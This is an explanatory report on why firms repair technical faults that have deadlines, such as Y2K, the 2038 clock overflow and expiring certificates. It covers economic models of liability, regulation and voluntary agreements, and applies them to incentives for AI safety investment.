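# Technical Risks with a Deadline: When Industry Repairs Them Unprompted, When Mandates or Liability Are Needed, and What Follows for AI Safety

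## Technical risks with a date, and the pressures that get them repaired

Some faults in computer systems have a deadline for repair. Programs that stored the year as two digits were going to misread 1 January 2000. A flaw in a popular product becomes much easier to exploit on the day its details go public. Much of today's encryption will stop protecting data once someone builds a large enough quantum computer. Engineers can see these problems coming, sometimes decades ahead, but the repair can still come late or not at all.

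Suppose a firm learns that one of its systems will, or may, fail by a certain date. Repairing it costs money now, because staff have to find the faulty code, change it and test it, and the work gives the firm nothing new to sell. If the firm did nothing, it would suffer some of the damage itself, but part would fall on customers, suppliers and people who have never heard of the firm. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a 1999 report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, explained why managers found it easy to wait. The repair competed poorly for attention with market share and product development, its cost was hard to justify to shareholders, and few people wanted their name on an attempt that might fail.

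The same question now applies to AI developers, because they began writing their own safety policies, called frontier safety frameworks, before any law required it. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have still called for regulation. A Lawfare article on the design of a regulator describes a collective action problem as central to AI risk, because a developer that takes care alone may lose ground to one that does not.

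### Choice, law and lawsuits

Self-remediation means that a firm finds and repairs a technical risk without a legal duty to do so, whatever its motive. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, gives three reasons why a profit-seeking firm might act: the change saves money; investors, lenders, insurers, customers or workers press for it; or the firm hopes to head off regulation or legal liability. A firm that repairs its systems because it fears a new statute therefore still counts as self-remediating. So a record of voluntary repair does not show what the same firms would do if the threat of a statute went away.

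A mandate is a legal duty to do stated work, usually by a set date, backed by an authority that can check the work and penalise failure. Without checks and penalties, it is closer to advice. *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) describes the conventional view of regulation as a choice between leaving businesses to their own judgement and threatening them with sanctions. The paper examines approaches between these two. In self-regulation, an industry or firm writes its own rules, and in meta-regulation, government presses firms to do so and monitors how they do it.

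Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, which victims enforce by suing. It can still prompt a repair beforehand, since a firm that expects to pay has a reason to be careful. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compares liability with regulation, which requires a firm to meet a standard of care before it may engage in an activity. Under liability, the firm chooses its own level of care and pays if something goes wrong, though it pays less than the full harm if its assets run out, and nothing if nobody sues. Timing matters for a risk with a date because an inspector can visit a year before the deadline, while a plaintiff usually has to wait until the system has failed.

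### Pressure from outside the law

Customers are one source of the considerable pressure on firms that comes neither from legal duty nor from the firms' own choice. A large buyer can refuse to deal with suppliers who have not done the work. In *The New Self-Governance*, Maurer argues that almost all of industry's increasingly effective self-governance since the 1980s rests on the leverage that big retailers and manufacturers have over their supply chains. His six cases range from coffee and dolphin-safe tuna to artificial DNA.

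Auditors and insurers also press for repairs, but less publicly. An insurer can make an audit a condition of cover, and the audit may alert senior managers to an unrepaired system. Harihareswara (2019) discusses what made institutions take the year 2000 problem seriously in a blog post, *Comparing Y2K and Climate Change*. She points to auditors whose work insurers often required, and who disclosed a lot that neither customers nor the public had asked for.

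Payment networks can apply more direct pressure because they write the rules on who bears a loss. From October 2015, the big card networks could make American banks and merchants without chip-card equipment bear the cost of certain card fraud. EMV Connection's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?*, a guide for the American card industry, says this "is not a mandate". A merchant who kept the old terminal paid no penalty for missing the date, but could have to pay for counterfeit-card fraud. The industry calls this a liability shift, a slightly confusing name here because the networks' own rules move the loss and nobody has to sue.

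Another pressure is the publication of a firm's faults. Google Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that looks for unknown flaws in software, sends the maker of the product a technical description and gives it 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets the deadline, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team also tells the public, within about a week of reporting a flaw, who received the report, which product it concerns and when the 90 days run out. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. If Apple missed that date, it would owe no fine, but anyone could read the details of a flaw that its customers still had on their computers.

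Law and publicity can also work together. Harrison describes pollutant inventories, under which the law requires factories to report their discharges but not to reduce them. The reporting is mandated, but any reduction that follows is self-remediation, as is a repair that a firm makes under pressure from a customer, an insurer or a card network.

### Fixed, set and uncertain deadlines

Some technical risks have a fixed deadline, meaning a date nobody can move. Many computers keep time by counting seconds from the start of 1970. At 03:14:08 UTC on 19 January 2038, the count will pass 2,147,483,647, the largest number a signed 32-bit integer can hold. Software that still stores the time in such an integer may then jump to an invalid date. DeMaio (2026), in *Open-Source Community Tackling Y2K38 Epoch*, expects failures ranging from subtle data corruption to crashes.

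A set deadline is a date that a legislature, regulator, standards body or firm chooses and can postpone. The October 2015 date for chip cards was one example. The card networks had enough discretion over such dates that, for cash machines, Mastercard chose October 2016 while the other networks' liability shifts began only in October 2017.

An uncertain deadline is an unknown date on which a risk becomes real, such as the day someone builds the first quantum computer able to break today's encryption.

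These differences should matter to a manager who would rather wait. Lobbying can't change the 2038 date. If people have set the date, the firm can ask them for more time, and a firm that expects an extension may reasonably start late. When the date is uncertain, waiting one more year can look sensible every year.

### Five features for comparing cases

The kind of deadline is only part of what makes one case unlike another. Five questions allow a comparison between things as different as a computer clock and a payment terminal:

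1. Does the firm know the date?
2. Does it know the repair?
3. Can it test the repair beforehand?
4. How much of the damage falls on the firm itself?
5. Is the work over once the firm has done it?

The 2038 fault has a clear date, but a firm can know a date and still notice no effect when it passes. Windows computers rely on a set of certificates to check that they start up with trusted software, and the ones that Microsoft issued in 2011 begin to expire in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a computer that reaches its expiry date without the replacements will still start and operate normally. Its owner stands to lose protection against new threats to the start-up process, but nobody notices that loss right away.

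Programmers have long known that they can repair the 2038 problem by storing the time in a wider number. But DeMaio points out that common protocols for communication between computers, including one for managing network equipment, carry timestamps as 32-bit values, so a developer who widens the number at one end has to make sure the other end can still read it. The repair can therefore require agreement among many firms, even when it is simple within one.

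The 2038 fault is unusually easy to test for. Developers at openSUSE, which produces a version of the Linux operating system, set a build system's clock forward to 2038. Many packages, including editors, compilers and Python libraries, failed to compile or failed their own tests, and the developers have since corrected several. They found these problems twelve years early and at little risk to anyone, whereas a firm facing a danger that does not exist yet can rehearse much less.

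How the damage is divided between the firm and others is the feature most directly tied to money. Suppose a repair costs *c*, the unrepaired system would fail with probability *p*, the failure would do harm *h*, and a fraction *s* of that harm would fall on the firm. A firm that counts only its own losses will repair if *c* < *p* × *s* × *h*. For everyone taken together, the repair is worth doing if *c* < *p* × *h*. In an invented example, the repair costs $3 million, the chance of failure is one half, the harm would be $20 million, and a fifth of it would fall on the firm. The firm expects to lose $2 million by waiting, which is less than the cost of the repair, so it waits. Everyone together expects to lose $10 million, so the repair is worth doing. Most of the pressures above change this calculation. Liability and the card networks' rule raise *s*, and a mandate adds a penalty for not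 repairing. Publication probably raises both *p*, because attackers also read what is published, and *s*, because customers learn whom to blame.

*A precautionary tale* (Phillimore and Davison, 2002) asked why governments and corporations acted so swiftly on the year 2000 problem and not on environmental dangers. One reason it gave, as Slate reported it, was that the problem was a discrete event that would be over once firms had fixed their computers by 1 January 2000. Another was that the computer industry routinely patches and upgrades its products. Some work remained after the deadline, though. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, includes a warning that organisations still had to replace temporary patches with permanent ones, and that most of the fixes abroad consisted of turning the computer's clock back. Work on the 2038 fault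 may never quite end either, because, as DeMaio warns, any new feature can bring the fault back if a programmer uses the wrong type of number.

### The evidence and its weak points

Evidence on what makes firms repair things comes from economic theory, case histories, records of repair times, and panel studies (statistical studies that follow many firms over several years).

Shavell's conclusions depend on what he assumes firms and regulators know. In his basic model, every firm knows exactly how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how that harm varies across firms and so has to set one standard for all of them. In an extension, the regulator knows something about the danger that the firms do not, and regulation can then also correct for firms that underestimate the risk. Deciding which version is closer to a given industry requires evidence from outside the model.

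Histories describe real firms but lack a comparison group, so they can't show how firms would have handled the year 2000 without regulators or lawyers. Harihareswara started from an internet commenter's claim that only public panic made executives act. After what she estimated was a few hours with the academic literature, she had found that the mass media, regulators, industry groups, auditors and insurers were all putting pressure on firms at about the same time. This is a good reason to doubt that panic was the only cause, but it doesn't show which of these pressures was needed. The record is also incomplete. The Senate committee noted that companies and countries had no incentive to report their failures. On the official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

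Records of how long software makers took to fix flaws are closer to measurement, but they cover only the flaws someone found and documented.

Panel studies have numbers and a comparison group, but firms choose whether to join the programmes being studied. Many of these studies test a voluntary programme, a set of commitments that firms choose to take on under an industry body or a government, by comparing members with non-members. If the members are firms that would have improved anyway, the comparison overstates the programme's effect. It can also understate the effect. Harrison recounts a dispute over energy-saving programmes in which one analyst argued that those who join might otherwise have done less than the non-members. She thinks this is more likely where a programme pays people to take part, and that overstatement is more common in the open challenges that governments now issue to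 industry.

She also distinguishes three comparisons that evaluators tend to confuse. The easiest is to compare a firm's performance with that of an earlier year. It is harder to compare it with what the firm would have done without the programme. The hardest is to compare it with what another policy, such as a mandate, would have achieved, which is the comparison a government needs when choosing between that policy and the programme. Often the data are insufficient for even the easiest comparison. The European Commission examined 137 voluntary environmental agreements in 1997 and found that 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results, and 47 did not require any monitoring.

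## What economic theory says about liability, regulation and voluntary action

Economists have modelled what happens to a neglected repair when victims can sue, when the law requires the work, and when lawmakers bargain with firms for a promise to do it. The conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions, and applying every model to the same invented example makes this easier to see.

Suppose a repair costs $10 million and lowers a system's chance of causing $1 billion of harm from 2% to 0.5%. Expected harm falls from $20 million to $5 million, so the repair is worth $15 million to society as a whole. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm gains the same $15 million, which exceeds the cost of the repair, so it makes the repair.

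### Lawsuits or rules

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, named four facts that bear on the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape suit, and what each system costs to administer. All but the last appear in the formal model that Shavell wrote as a companion piece. A firm there chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to minimise

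*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident given that spending, *h* is the harm, *q* is the chance that victims sue, and *y* is the firm's assets. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a court can't collect money that the firm doesn't have.

A low *q* weakens liability. If victims would sue only half the time, the repair saves the firm $7.5 million instead of $15 million, so the firm doesn't make it. Shavell had in mind harms that are hard to trace to a source, appear only after many years, or are spread so thinly over many people that nobody finds a lawsuit worthwhile. The case for regulation is therefore stronger when firms have a good chance of escaping suit.

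Small assets also weaken the firm's incentive to make the repair. If the firm owns only $200 million, that is the most it can lose, and the repair saves it 1.5% of $200 million, or $3 million. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. The problem grows with the size of the potential harm. If the harm were $10 billion, the repair would be worth $150 million to society but still only $3 million to the firm. Shavell points out that even a large firm can often do harm that is great in relation to its assets. The firm could insure against the harm its assets wouldn't cover, but it has little reason to pay premiums against losses it would never bear.

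These two weaknesses compound each other. In the example, the firm repairs only if *q* × min(*h*, *y*) is above about $667 million, which is $10 million divided by 1.5%. Even a firm that could pay the full $1 billion will repair only if it expects at least a two-in-three chance of a lawsuit.

Shavell's formula leaves out harm to the firm itself, but this can be added. If $700 million of the $1 billion would be the firm's own loss, the repair saves it an expected $10.5 million, which is more than it costs, so the firm repairs even without a law. The firm must be worth at least $700 million to lose that much. If its own loss were $600 million, the expected saving would be $9 million, less than the repair costs, and the firm would leave the fault alone. Liability may then only have to make up the difference. A firm that would lose $500 million itself, and could pay for the other $500 million,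 will repair if it thinks the chance that victims sue is above one in three.

Either liability or regulation can work better, depending on what the regulator and the firms know. In Shavell's basic model, this consideration favours liability, because the regulator has to set one standard for every firm. Suppose the example includes a second firm with the same repair cost and the same odds, but only $400 million of possible harm. Its repair would cost $10 million and prevent $6 million of expected harm, so it shouldn't repair. A regulator who can't tell the two firms apart calculates that a repair prevents $10.5 million of expected harm on average, and orders both to do the work. Society gains $5 million on the first firm and loses $4 million on the second, for a net gain of $1 million. Under full liability, only the more dangerous firm repairs, and society gains the whole $5 million. But if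 victims sue only half the time, neither firm repairs, and the mandate is better because it still produces the $1 million net gain.

Shavell's numerical example shows the same pattern. Possible harms are spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000, and the best single standard requires firms to spend $86.12 on care. Liability works better than that standard when firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65% chance. At $60,000 and 50%, the standard works better. In the cases where liability works better, adding a standard improves the result further, but the standard should be lower, at $70 or $76, because it only has to bind firms whose liability is too small to make them take enough care.

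A regulator's knowledge can favour regulation in Shavell's extended model, which adds a component of harm that only the regulator can see. When that component is $0, $10,000 or $20,000, the best standard to set alongside liability is zero, $70 or $81, respectively. This result assumes that the regulator can't tell firms what it knows, which Shavell justifies by noting that some information is too complex or technical to convey. That justification looks weak for a software fault that an engineer can describe on one page, and a public warning might achieve much of what the standard would.

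Administrative cost, which Shavell discusses outside the formal model, favours liability because courts act only after harm has happened, while a regulator has to check firms whether or not anything goes wrong. The repair in the example leaves society $5 million better off, so a mandate that costs more than $5 million per firm to administer would cost society more than it gains.

Shavell thinks the actual division between lawsuits and regulation roughly fits these considerations. A lawsuit is enough when someone chops down a tree and it hits a neighbour's garage, because that person knew more about the tree than any authority could, can probably pay, and is easy to identify. Regulation is better suited to nuclear accidents and asbestos, because they can cause losses beyond any firm's means, and a cancer may be impossible to trace to one workplace. He acknowledges that interest groups also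 shape the law.

Technical risks with a deadline don't clearly favour either liability or regulation. A firm usually knows its own systems better than an inspector does, which favours liability, but a failure that passes through several suppliers' systems may be hard to attribute to any of them. In Shavell's model, a firm also chooses its level of care only once, whereas a real firm can postpone the work, especially if it expects the authority to grant an extension.

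### Guessing what a court will demand

Shavell argued for adding regulation to liability because some victims don't sue and some firms can't pay for the harm they cause. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson argued in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990) that liability can go wrong even without these problems if firms are unsure what the law will require of them.

In Shavell's formula, a firm that loses a lawsuit pays no matter how careful it was, whereas under a negligence rule it pays only if a court later decides that it took too little care. In the working-paper version by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), the firm minimises *C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*) × *R*(*x*), where *C* is the cost of care, *A* is the expected harm from accidents, and *R* is the chance that a court will find that level of care inadequate. Taking more care reduces the expected harm, which the firm counts only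 to the extent that it expects to lose in court. It also improves the firm's chance of winning, which can be worth much more to the firm than the harm prevented.

The balance between these effects depends on how unsure the firm is. In the running example, expected harm is $20 million without the repair and $5 million with it. Suppose the firm sees a 90% chance that a court would hold it liable if it did nothing, and a 10% chance that a court would hold it liable even after the repair. Its expected liability is $18 million if it waits and $0.5 million if it repairs. The repair saves it $17.5 million, so it would be willing to spend $17 million on work that is worth only $15 million to society. If the law is less clear, and those chances are 50% and 40%, its expected liability is $10 million if it waits and $2 million if it repairs. Repairing then saves it only $8 million, so it waits.

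Kolstad and colleagues prove in general that a little uncertainty about the legal standard leads to too much care, and a lot leads to too little. Firms also do too little when extra care is expensive, or when they expect courts to be lenient. The paper uses car accidents as an example of little uncertainty. Its example of great uncertainty is genetic engineering, then a new technology, because nobody could say in advance how much testing a court would think sufficient.

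A minimum standard can help firms that do too little because it changes what they expect from the courts. In the murky case, the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would accept doing nothing, a 10% chance that it would require the repair, and a 40% chance that it would require more than the repair. Suppose a regulator then requires a small first step, such as an inventory of affected systems, that prevents no harm by itself. The firm concludes that no court will accept less than the inventory and, since few legal standards will match the minimum exactly, that a court will require more. The chances of the other two outcomes rise in proportion, to 20% for the repair and 80% for more than the repair. If the firm stops at the inventory, its expected liability is $20 million. If it repairs, its expected liability is 80% of $5 million, or $4 million. Repairing reduces its expected liability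 by $16 million, so the firm repairs even though the regulator didn't require it.

This is why Kolstad and colleagues conclude that a standard used alongside liability should be lower than the level of care that is best for society. If firms already take too much care because they fear being sued, adding a standard increases the waste.

These results depend on an assumption about how a firm interprets the standard, as the working paper acknowledges. Kolstad and colleagues make the simplest assumption, that the firm rules out anything below the minimum and keeps its remaining beliefs in the same proportions. But a manager could also read the inventory rule as an official statement of what is enough, and do nothing beyond the inventory. A safe harbour, which protects a firm from some liability if it has met stated conditions, would make that reading correct. A low minimum can therefore support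 liability when compliance is no defence in court, but could undermine it when compliance is a full defence. Kolstad and colleagues noted that no court at the time accepted compliance as a full defence to a negligence claim.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, treated the 1990 result as a conjecture and set out to complete the argument. D'Antoni and Tabbach, in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, offer a different argument for combining the two tools. They consider harms that money can only partly compensate, such as death or serious injury. Where victims can also affect their own exposure to the risk, the best policy may combine liability with a safety standard.

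### Promises made under threat of a law

A government can also get firms to act by threatening a mandate and accepting a promise instead. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a polluter that negotiates with a regulator while the legislature might impose a mandate.

To see how such a bargain can work in the repair example, suppose a statute would order the full repair, but its paperwork and inflexible rules would raise the firm's cost from $10 million to $14 million. Partial repairs are also possible, and each dollar of work prevents the same amount of harm. If the statute has a 50% chance of passing, refusing to negotiate has an expected cost of $7 million, so the firm will accept any agreement that costs it less. A regulator who cares only about preventing harm can expect $5 million worth of repairs from waiting for the legislature, half of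 the full $10 million. Any agreement for between $5 million and $7 million of work therefore leaves both better off. The stronger the regulator's bargaining position, the closer the agreement will be to $7 million.

At a 50% chance of legislation, even a regulator that can dictate terms doesn't get the full repair. At 80%, the firm will accept up to $11.2 million and the regulator will want at least $8 million, so a strong regulator gets the whole repair and a weak one gets four-fifths of it. Segerson and Miceli reach a similar result for a single firm. An agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and a likelier law generally leads to more pollution control. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the socially best level, but this isn't guaranteed. The existence of an agreement is therefore weak evidence of how much work it requires, which makes the title of the version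 published a year later a fair question: *Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?* (1998).

The result depends mostly on the probability of legislation, which the example assumes without explaining. In practice, firms lobby to lower it. If a firm can bring it down from 80% to 50%, the most that even a strong regulator can extract falls from $10 million of repairs to $7 million. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, addressed this gap with a model that determines both the threatened rule and its probability instead of taking them as given.

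The example also assumes that the firm keeps its promise. It may not, since the European Commission found weak monitoring in voluntary environmental agreements. If the threat of a law fades once everyone has signed, an unmonitored firm has little reason to finish the work.

When several firms face the threat of legislation, each would prefer the others to do enough to avoid it. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely, but it doesn't necessarily prevent one. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a joint target, and found that some firms still have an incentive to take part. Their spending would also protect their rivals from the tax, but they can be better off than if they paid the tax themselves. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through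 Voluntary Agreements*, was more cautious about such agreements, because some in his models raise the cost of compliance and leave society worse off.

### Safety spending in an AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) addresses several of these questions together for AI. It considers one provider of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and at least two competing firms that use the model in their business. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider decides how much to invest in making the model safer, then bargains separately with each firm over the fee for using it. Each firm adds as much further safety training as it wants. Finally, the firms compete for customers.

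When the chatbot causes an accident, the firm using it bears the loss, through a damaged reputation or a fine. In the basic version, the provider bears none of this loss, but it can charge more for a safer model. More safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. Tsoy notes that the formula for this relationship matches one that Gordon and Loeb used in 2002 for the risk of security breaches.

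In equilibrium, each firm has a target level of safety and adds to the provider's work until it reaches that target. Competition generally pushes the target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so the industry gains less than the firm does. But the target falls as the number of firms grows, because each firm earns less from a given improvement.

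The provider may invest too little. Suppose the $10 million repair would save each of five firms in this market $3 million, and the provider could capture half of the total gain through its fees. It would earn an extra $7.5 million, which is less than the repair costs, so it doesn't repair. The firms could cover the missing $2.5 million and still gain, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided how much to invest, so the payment never happens. Tsoy identifies this as a collective-action problem. Firms that could sign a joint contract with the provider beforehand might solve it without any law.

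The shortfall can be large. Suppose the firms pay a flat subscription, the provider captures half of the gain, and the parameter for how well its safety data carry over to the firms' tasks is one half. Under Tsoy's formulas, the provider's safety level is then a quarter of what would be best for the industry, as long as the firms are still adding to it.

Regulating the firms and regulating the provider have different effects. If each firm's target is 100 units of safety and the provider supplies 40, each firm adds 60. A rule requiring finished products to reach 80 then changes nothing. A rule requiring 120 raises safety to at least that level without reducing the provider's investment. If the rule instead requires the provider to supply 70, each firm cuts its contribution to 30 and safety stays at 100. Safety rises only if the provider must supply more than 100. Even so, a moderate requirement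 on the provider can raise the industry's total profit, because one investment serves every firm. In Tsoy's model, very strict rules may lead firms to stop using the AI or the provider to leave the market.

Other recent models differ on whether weak rules can reduce safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model one provider and one firm, and find that a weak rule can leave safety lower than no rule would. Tsoy finds no such effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's simpler cost formula and their omission of competition and bargaining. Until someone tests these assumptions against real markets, legislators can't be confident that a weak rule won't reduce safety.

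Tsoy also considers making the provider liable. If lawmakers only divide the existing liability between the provider and the firms, safety spending stays the same and the provider recovers its share through higher fees. This result holds only if everyone can pay what they owe. If a firm with $200 million uses a model from a provider with $2 billion, Shavell's argument suggests that moving the liability to the provider would matter, because the provider could lose the full $1 billion of harm. Adding new liability makes safety work more valuable but the whole business less profitable, which reduces the incentive to invest. Safety spending rises if the work can prevent most of the accident costs.

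The encouraging result about competition depends on accidents being expensive for the firms that cause them. If most of the harm falls on strangers who never sue, a firm gains little over its rivals by preventing it and sets a low safety target. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and limits the model to lower-impact errors that shrink predictably with more training data. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, where the potential harm is most likely to exceed what any developer could pay.

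## The Year 2000 problem: who made firms do the repairs

The economic models do not establish how much firms know about their own risks or how much of the damage they expect to bear. The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, offers evidence on both because firms in every industry had the same fault and fixed deadline but faced very different pressure to repair it.

### Two-digit years

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s left the century out of dates because space was expensive. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, computer memory cost about $1 per byte in the early 1960s, compared with about $1 per million bytes in 1999. The short date worked until a calculation crossed the end of the century. A program that calculates the length of a loan from 1998 to 2005 by subtracting 98 from 05 gets minus 93 years. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, also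 describes a 104-year-old American who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992 because her year of birth was recorded as "88".

Programmers kept using two-digit years after memory became cheap because new programs still had to exchange data with old ones. Few had expected their work to last until 2000.

Personal computers had their own version of the fault. The clock chip in many of them counted only the last two digits of the year, while separate memory stored the century, normally as 19. When the year rolled over to 00, the operating system received a date in 1900, outside its permitted range, and reset the date to 1980. Often the owner could fix this by entering the right date once. On some machines from 1994 and 1995, though, the clock went back to 1994 and no software could override it, so the owner had to replace the built-in start-up program or the whole computer.

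The hardest faults to find were in embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, alarms, medical devices and factory equipment. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates. Only three of those 83, about 4%, had a fault. Kraft still had to check all the controllers, because it would have to stop any production line it couldn't monitor and destroy any food it couldn't be sure was safe. Engineers knew in principle how to repair the fault, but a firm could spend most of its money on finding it.

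### Finding, changing and testing

Firms began with an inventory, but many had no reliable list of the systems they owned. Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting for several years, once addressed 60 IT directors from one large British group. None was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had typically kept their own altered, undocumented copies of the software and then left.

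A firm could fix a faulty program by expanding the year to four digits or by using a cheaper method called windowing. Expansion removed the ambiguity permanently, but the firm had to change every program, file and database that shared the date, sometimes along a whole supply chain. Windowing left the stored dates alone and added a rule for interpreting them, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. Connected systems had to use the same rule, and the fault would return once dates passed the end of the window. Many firms replaced their old systems instead, but they tended to add new features, run late and cut testing short.

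Testing took the most effort. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) coordinates five US regulators' supervision of banks, savings institutions and credit unions. According to its *Guidance Concerning Testing for Year 2000 Readiness* (1998), testing would take 50 to 60% of the time, money and staff that an institution needed to get ready.

The most direct way for firms to test for the problem was to move their clocks forward. In mid-1997, Chrysler shut down an assembly plant in Sterling Heights, Michigan, and set its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system then let nobody in or out, and the time clocks used for payroll failed. A Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test in 1998, expecting nothing unusual, and the computers shut down the reactor. Such tests let managers who doubted the danger see the failures before the deadline, at little risk to customers.

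### The slow start

The American computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about two-digit years in 1971, but the warning took more than two decades to reach most senior managers. A May 1995 survey of 535 British organisations found that 70% of IT managers but only 15% of senior managers were fully aware of the problem. Only 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit. The New York Stock Exchange acted earlier than most. It had finished a seven-year, $30 million project by December 1996, so it must have started around 1989.

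Most firms began repairs between 1996 and 1998. In *Reflection on Y2K*, Young (2000), an American project manager, guesses that more than half started at least a year too late. He heard several explanations. Managers saw a large expense that brought in no revenue, or they thought their systems did little with dates. Some planned to hand the work to contractors, or assumed that newly bought systems were free of the fault, though Young came across a system written in 1999 that still used two-digit years. His evidence is personal experience, but it fits the Senate committee's explanation of why managers found it easy to wait.

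Programs that handled future dates could fail before 2000. For example, a payment card that expired in 2000 could fail in 1997. The consultancy Cap Gemini found that, in a group of 128 large American companies, 7% had experienced a Y2K problem by December 1997 and 37% by March 1998. These failures warned firms before the deadline, which a fault with no earlier effects would not have done.

It is less clear whether waiting cost more. Young says that contractors kept raising their prices and that some eventually turned work away. Thomas says that the price of repairing a line of mainframe code fell from $1 to $2 in 1996 to a few pennies as automated tools improved, and that late starters could catch up. Young found the tools disappointing. Total estimates did rise at some large companies, from $300 million to $900 million at AT&T and from $8 million to $30 million at McDonald's. But if Thomas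 is right about the tools, early starters paid to develop them and everyone else benefited, so a firm could gain by letting others go first, even with a fixed deadline.

### The firm's own loss

Much of the damage would have fallen on the firm that owned the faulty system. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed. BP Exploration told its consultants that an error it found on its oil platforms was serious enough by itself to justify the whole Y2K programme. At a Senate hearing in July 1997, financial regulators generally indicated that self-interest should be enough to make firms act.

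Large companies outside finance spent heavily. General Motors expected to pay $890 million. By early 1999 the telephone industry had spent billions, and engineers had tested more than 80% of public network systems and considered them free of the fault.

Small firms behaved differently. In one survey that the Senate committee cited, more than 40% of 14 million small American businesses planned to do nothing. The committee thought that very small businesses might survive on manual processes until they could repair their computers, a policy known as fix on failure. It estimated that recovering from a critical failure would cost between $20,000 and $3.5 million, and that restoring the lost functions would take an average of 3 to 15 days. Waiting may have been sensible for some businesses, such as a shop that could write receipts by hand for a week, at least if its suppliers kept working.

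### Auditors, Visa and customers

Auditors reached the senior managers whom IT departments had often failed to convince. Companies usually prepare their accounts on the assumption that they will stay in business. By 1997, Thomas says, most audit firms had written to their clients that they could approve accounts on this basis only if the client had obtained certification for all its critical systems. Clients then rushed to get assurances from their suppliers. To sell new models, some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock. None of this required a new Y2K law, although the auditors' power came partly from older laws that require public companies to have an audit.

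Visa could threaten its member banks with fines. About a tenth of card terminals couldn't handle cards expiring after 1999, so Visa first asked banks to stop issuing such cards. It also set a deadline for banks to fix their systems. A year after that deadline, an estimated 1.3 million outlets still couldn't take the cards, and Visa prepared monthly fines for banks that had not corrected the fault. Thomas gives the maximum as £10,000 a month but also quotes a news report that puts the fines between £600 and £100,000, depending on a bank's volume of business. Visa had its own reason to act, since shoppers whose cards failed might blame Visa.

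These fines would have punished a bank for missing the deadline itself, unlike the later liability shift for chip cards. Even so, in the last days of December 1999, terminals that HSBC supplied to British shops began rejecting valid cards because they checked dates four working days ahead, into 2000. Retailers claimed $5 million in lost sales.

Large customers could require repairs by contract. Young's employer, a payment services company, had one client that insisted on test results and test dates in its 1998 renewal and could have ended the contract if the company missed them. From January 1997, customers could also use a standard definition of Year 2000 conformity from the British standards body BSI. Its four rules included that no value for the current date may interrupt a system's operation and that software must recognise 2000 as a leap year. Contracts increasingly cited these rules.

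This kind of pressure depends on how much each party needs the other. The FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, relayed 1998 deadlines for banks to assess the Y2K risk from their important customers. In principle, this extended the influence of bank supervisors to firms they did not supervise, such as factories. But in February 1999, the Senate committee had no reports of banks refusing loans over Y2K. Two months later, the head of the agency that supervises national banks testified that banks trying to tighten their lending terms had had limited success. Lending was competitive, and the banks had too little leverage over their borrowers.

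Banks also worried about each other, because a bank that repaired all its own systems could still lose money if a foreign bank failed to make a payment. Planned spending gave them reason to worry, since 49 Japanese banks together planned to spend $249 million, while Citicorp alone planned to spend $600 million. Between November 1997 and April 1998, managers at international banks set up a group called Global 2000. *Y2K* (2001), a case study based on interviews with participants, describes how the group monitored organisations it had doubts about, pressed regulators to act, and worked on shared charts of each country's readiness. The study presents the group as voluntary compliance, but the banks were also asking public authorities for help. Global 2000 paid for part of the research, so the study is weak evidence of how many repairs the group caused.

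### Bank examiners

The five regulators first wrote to financial institutions about the problem in June 1996. In a second statement, in May 1997, they strongly encouraged institutions to finish an inventory by 30 September 1997 and said they expected testing of critical systems to be well under way by the end of 1998, according to the FDIC.

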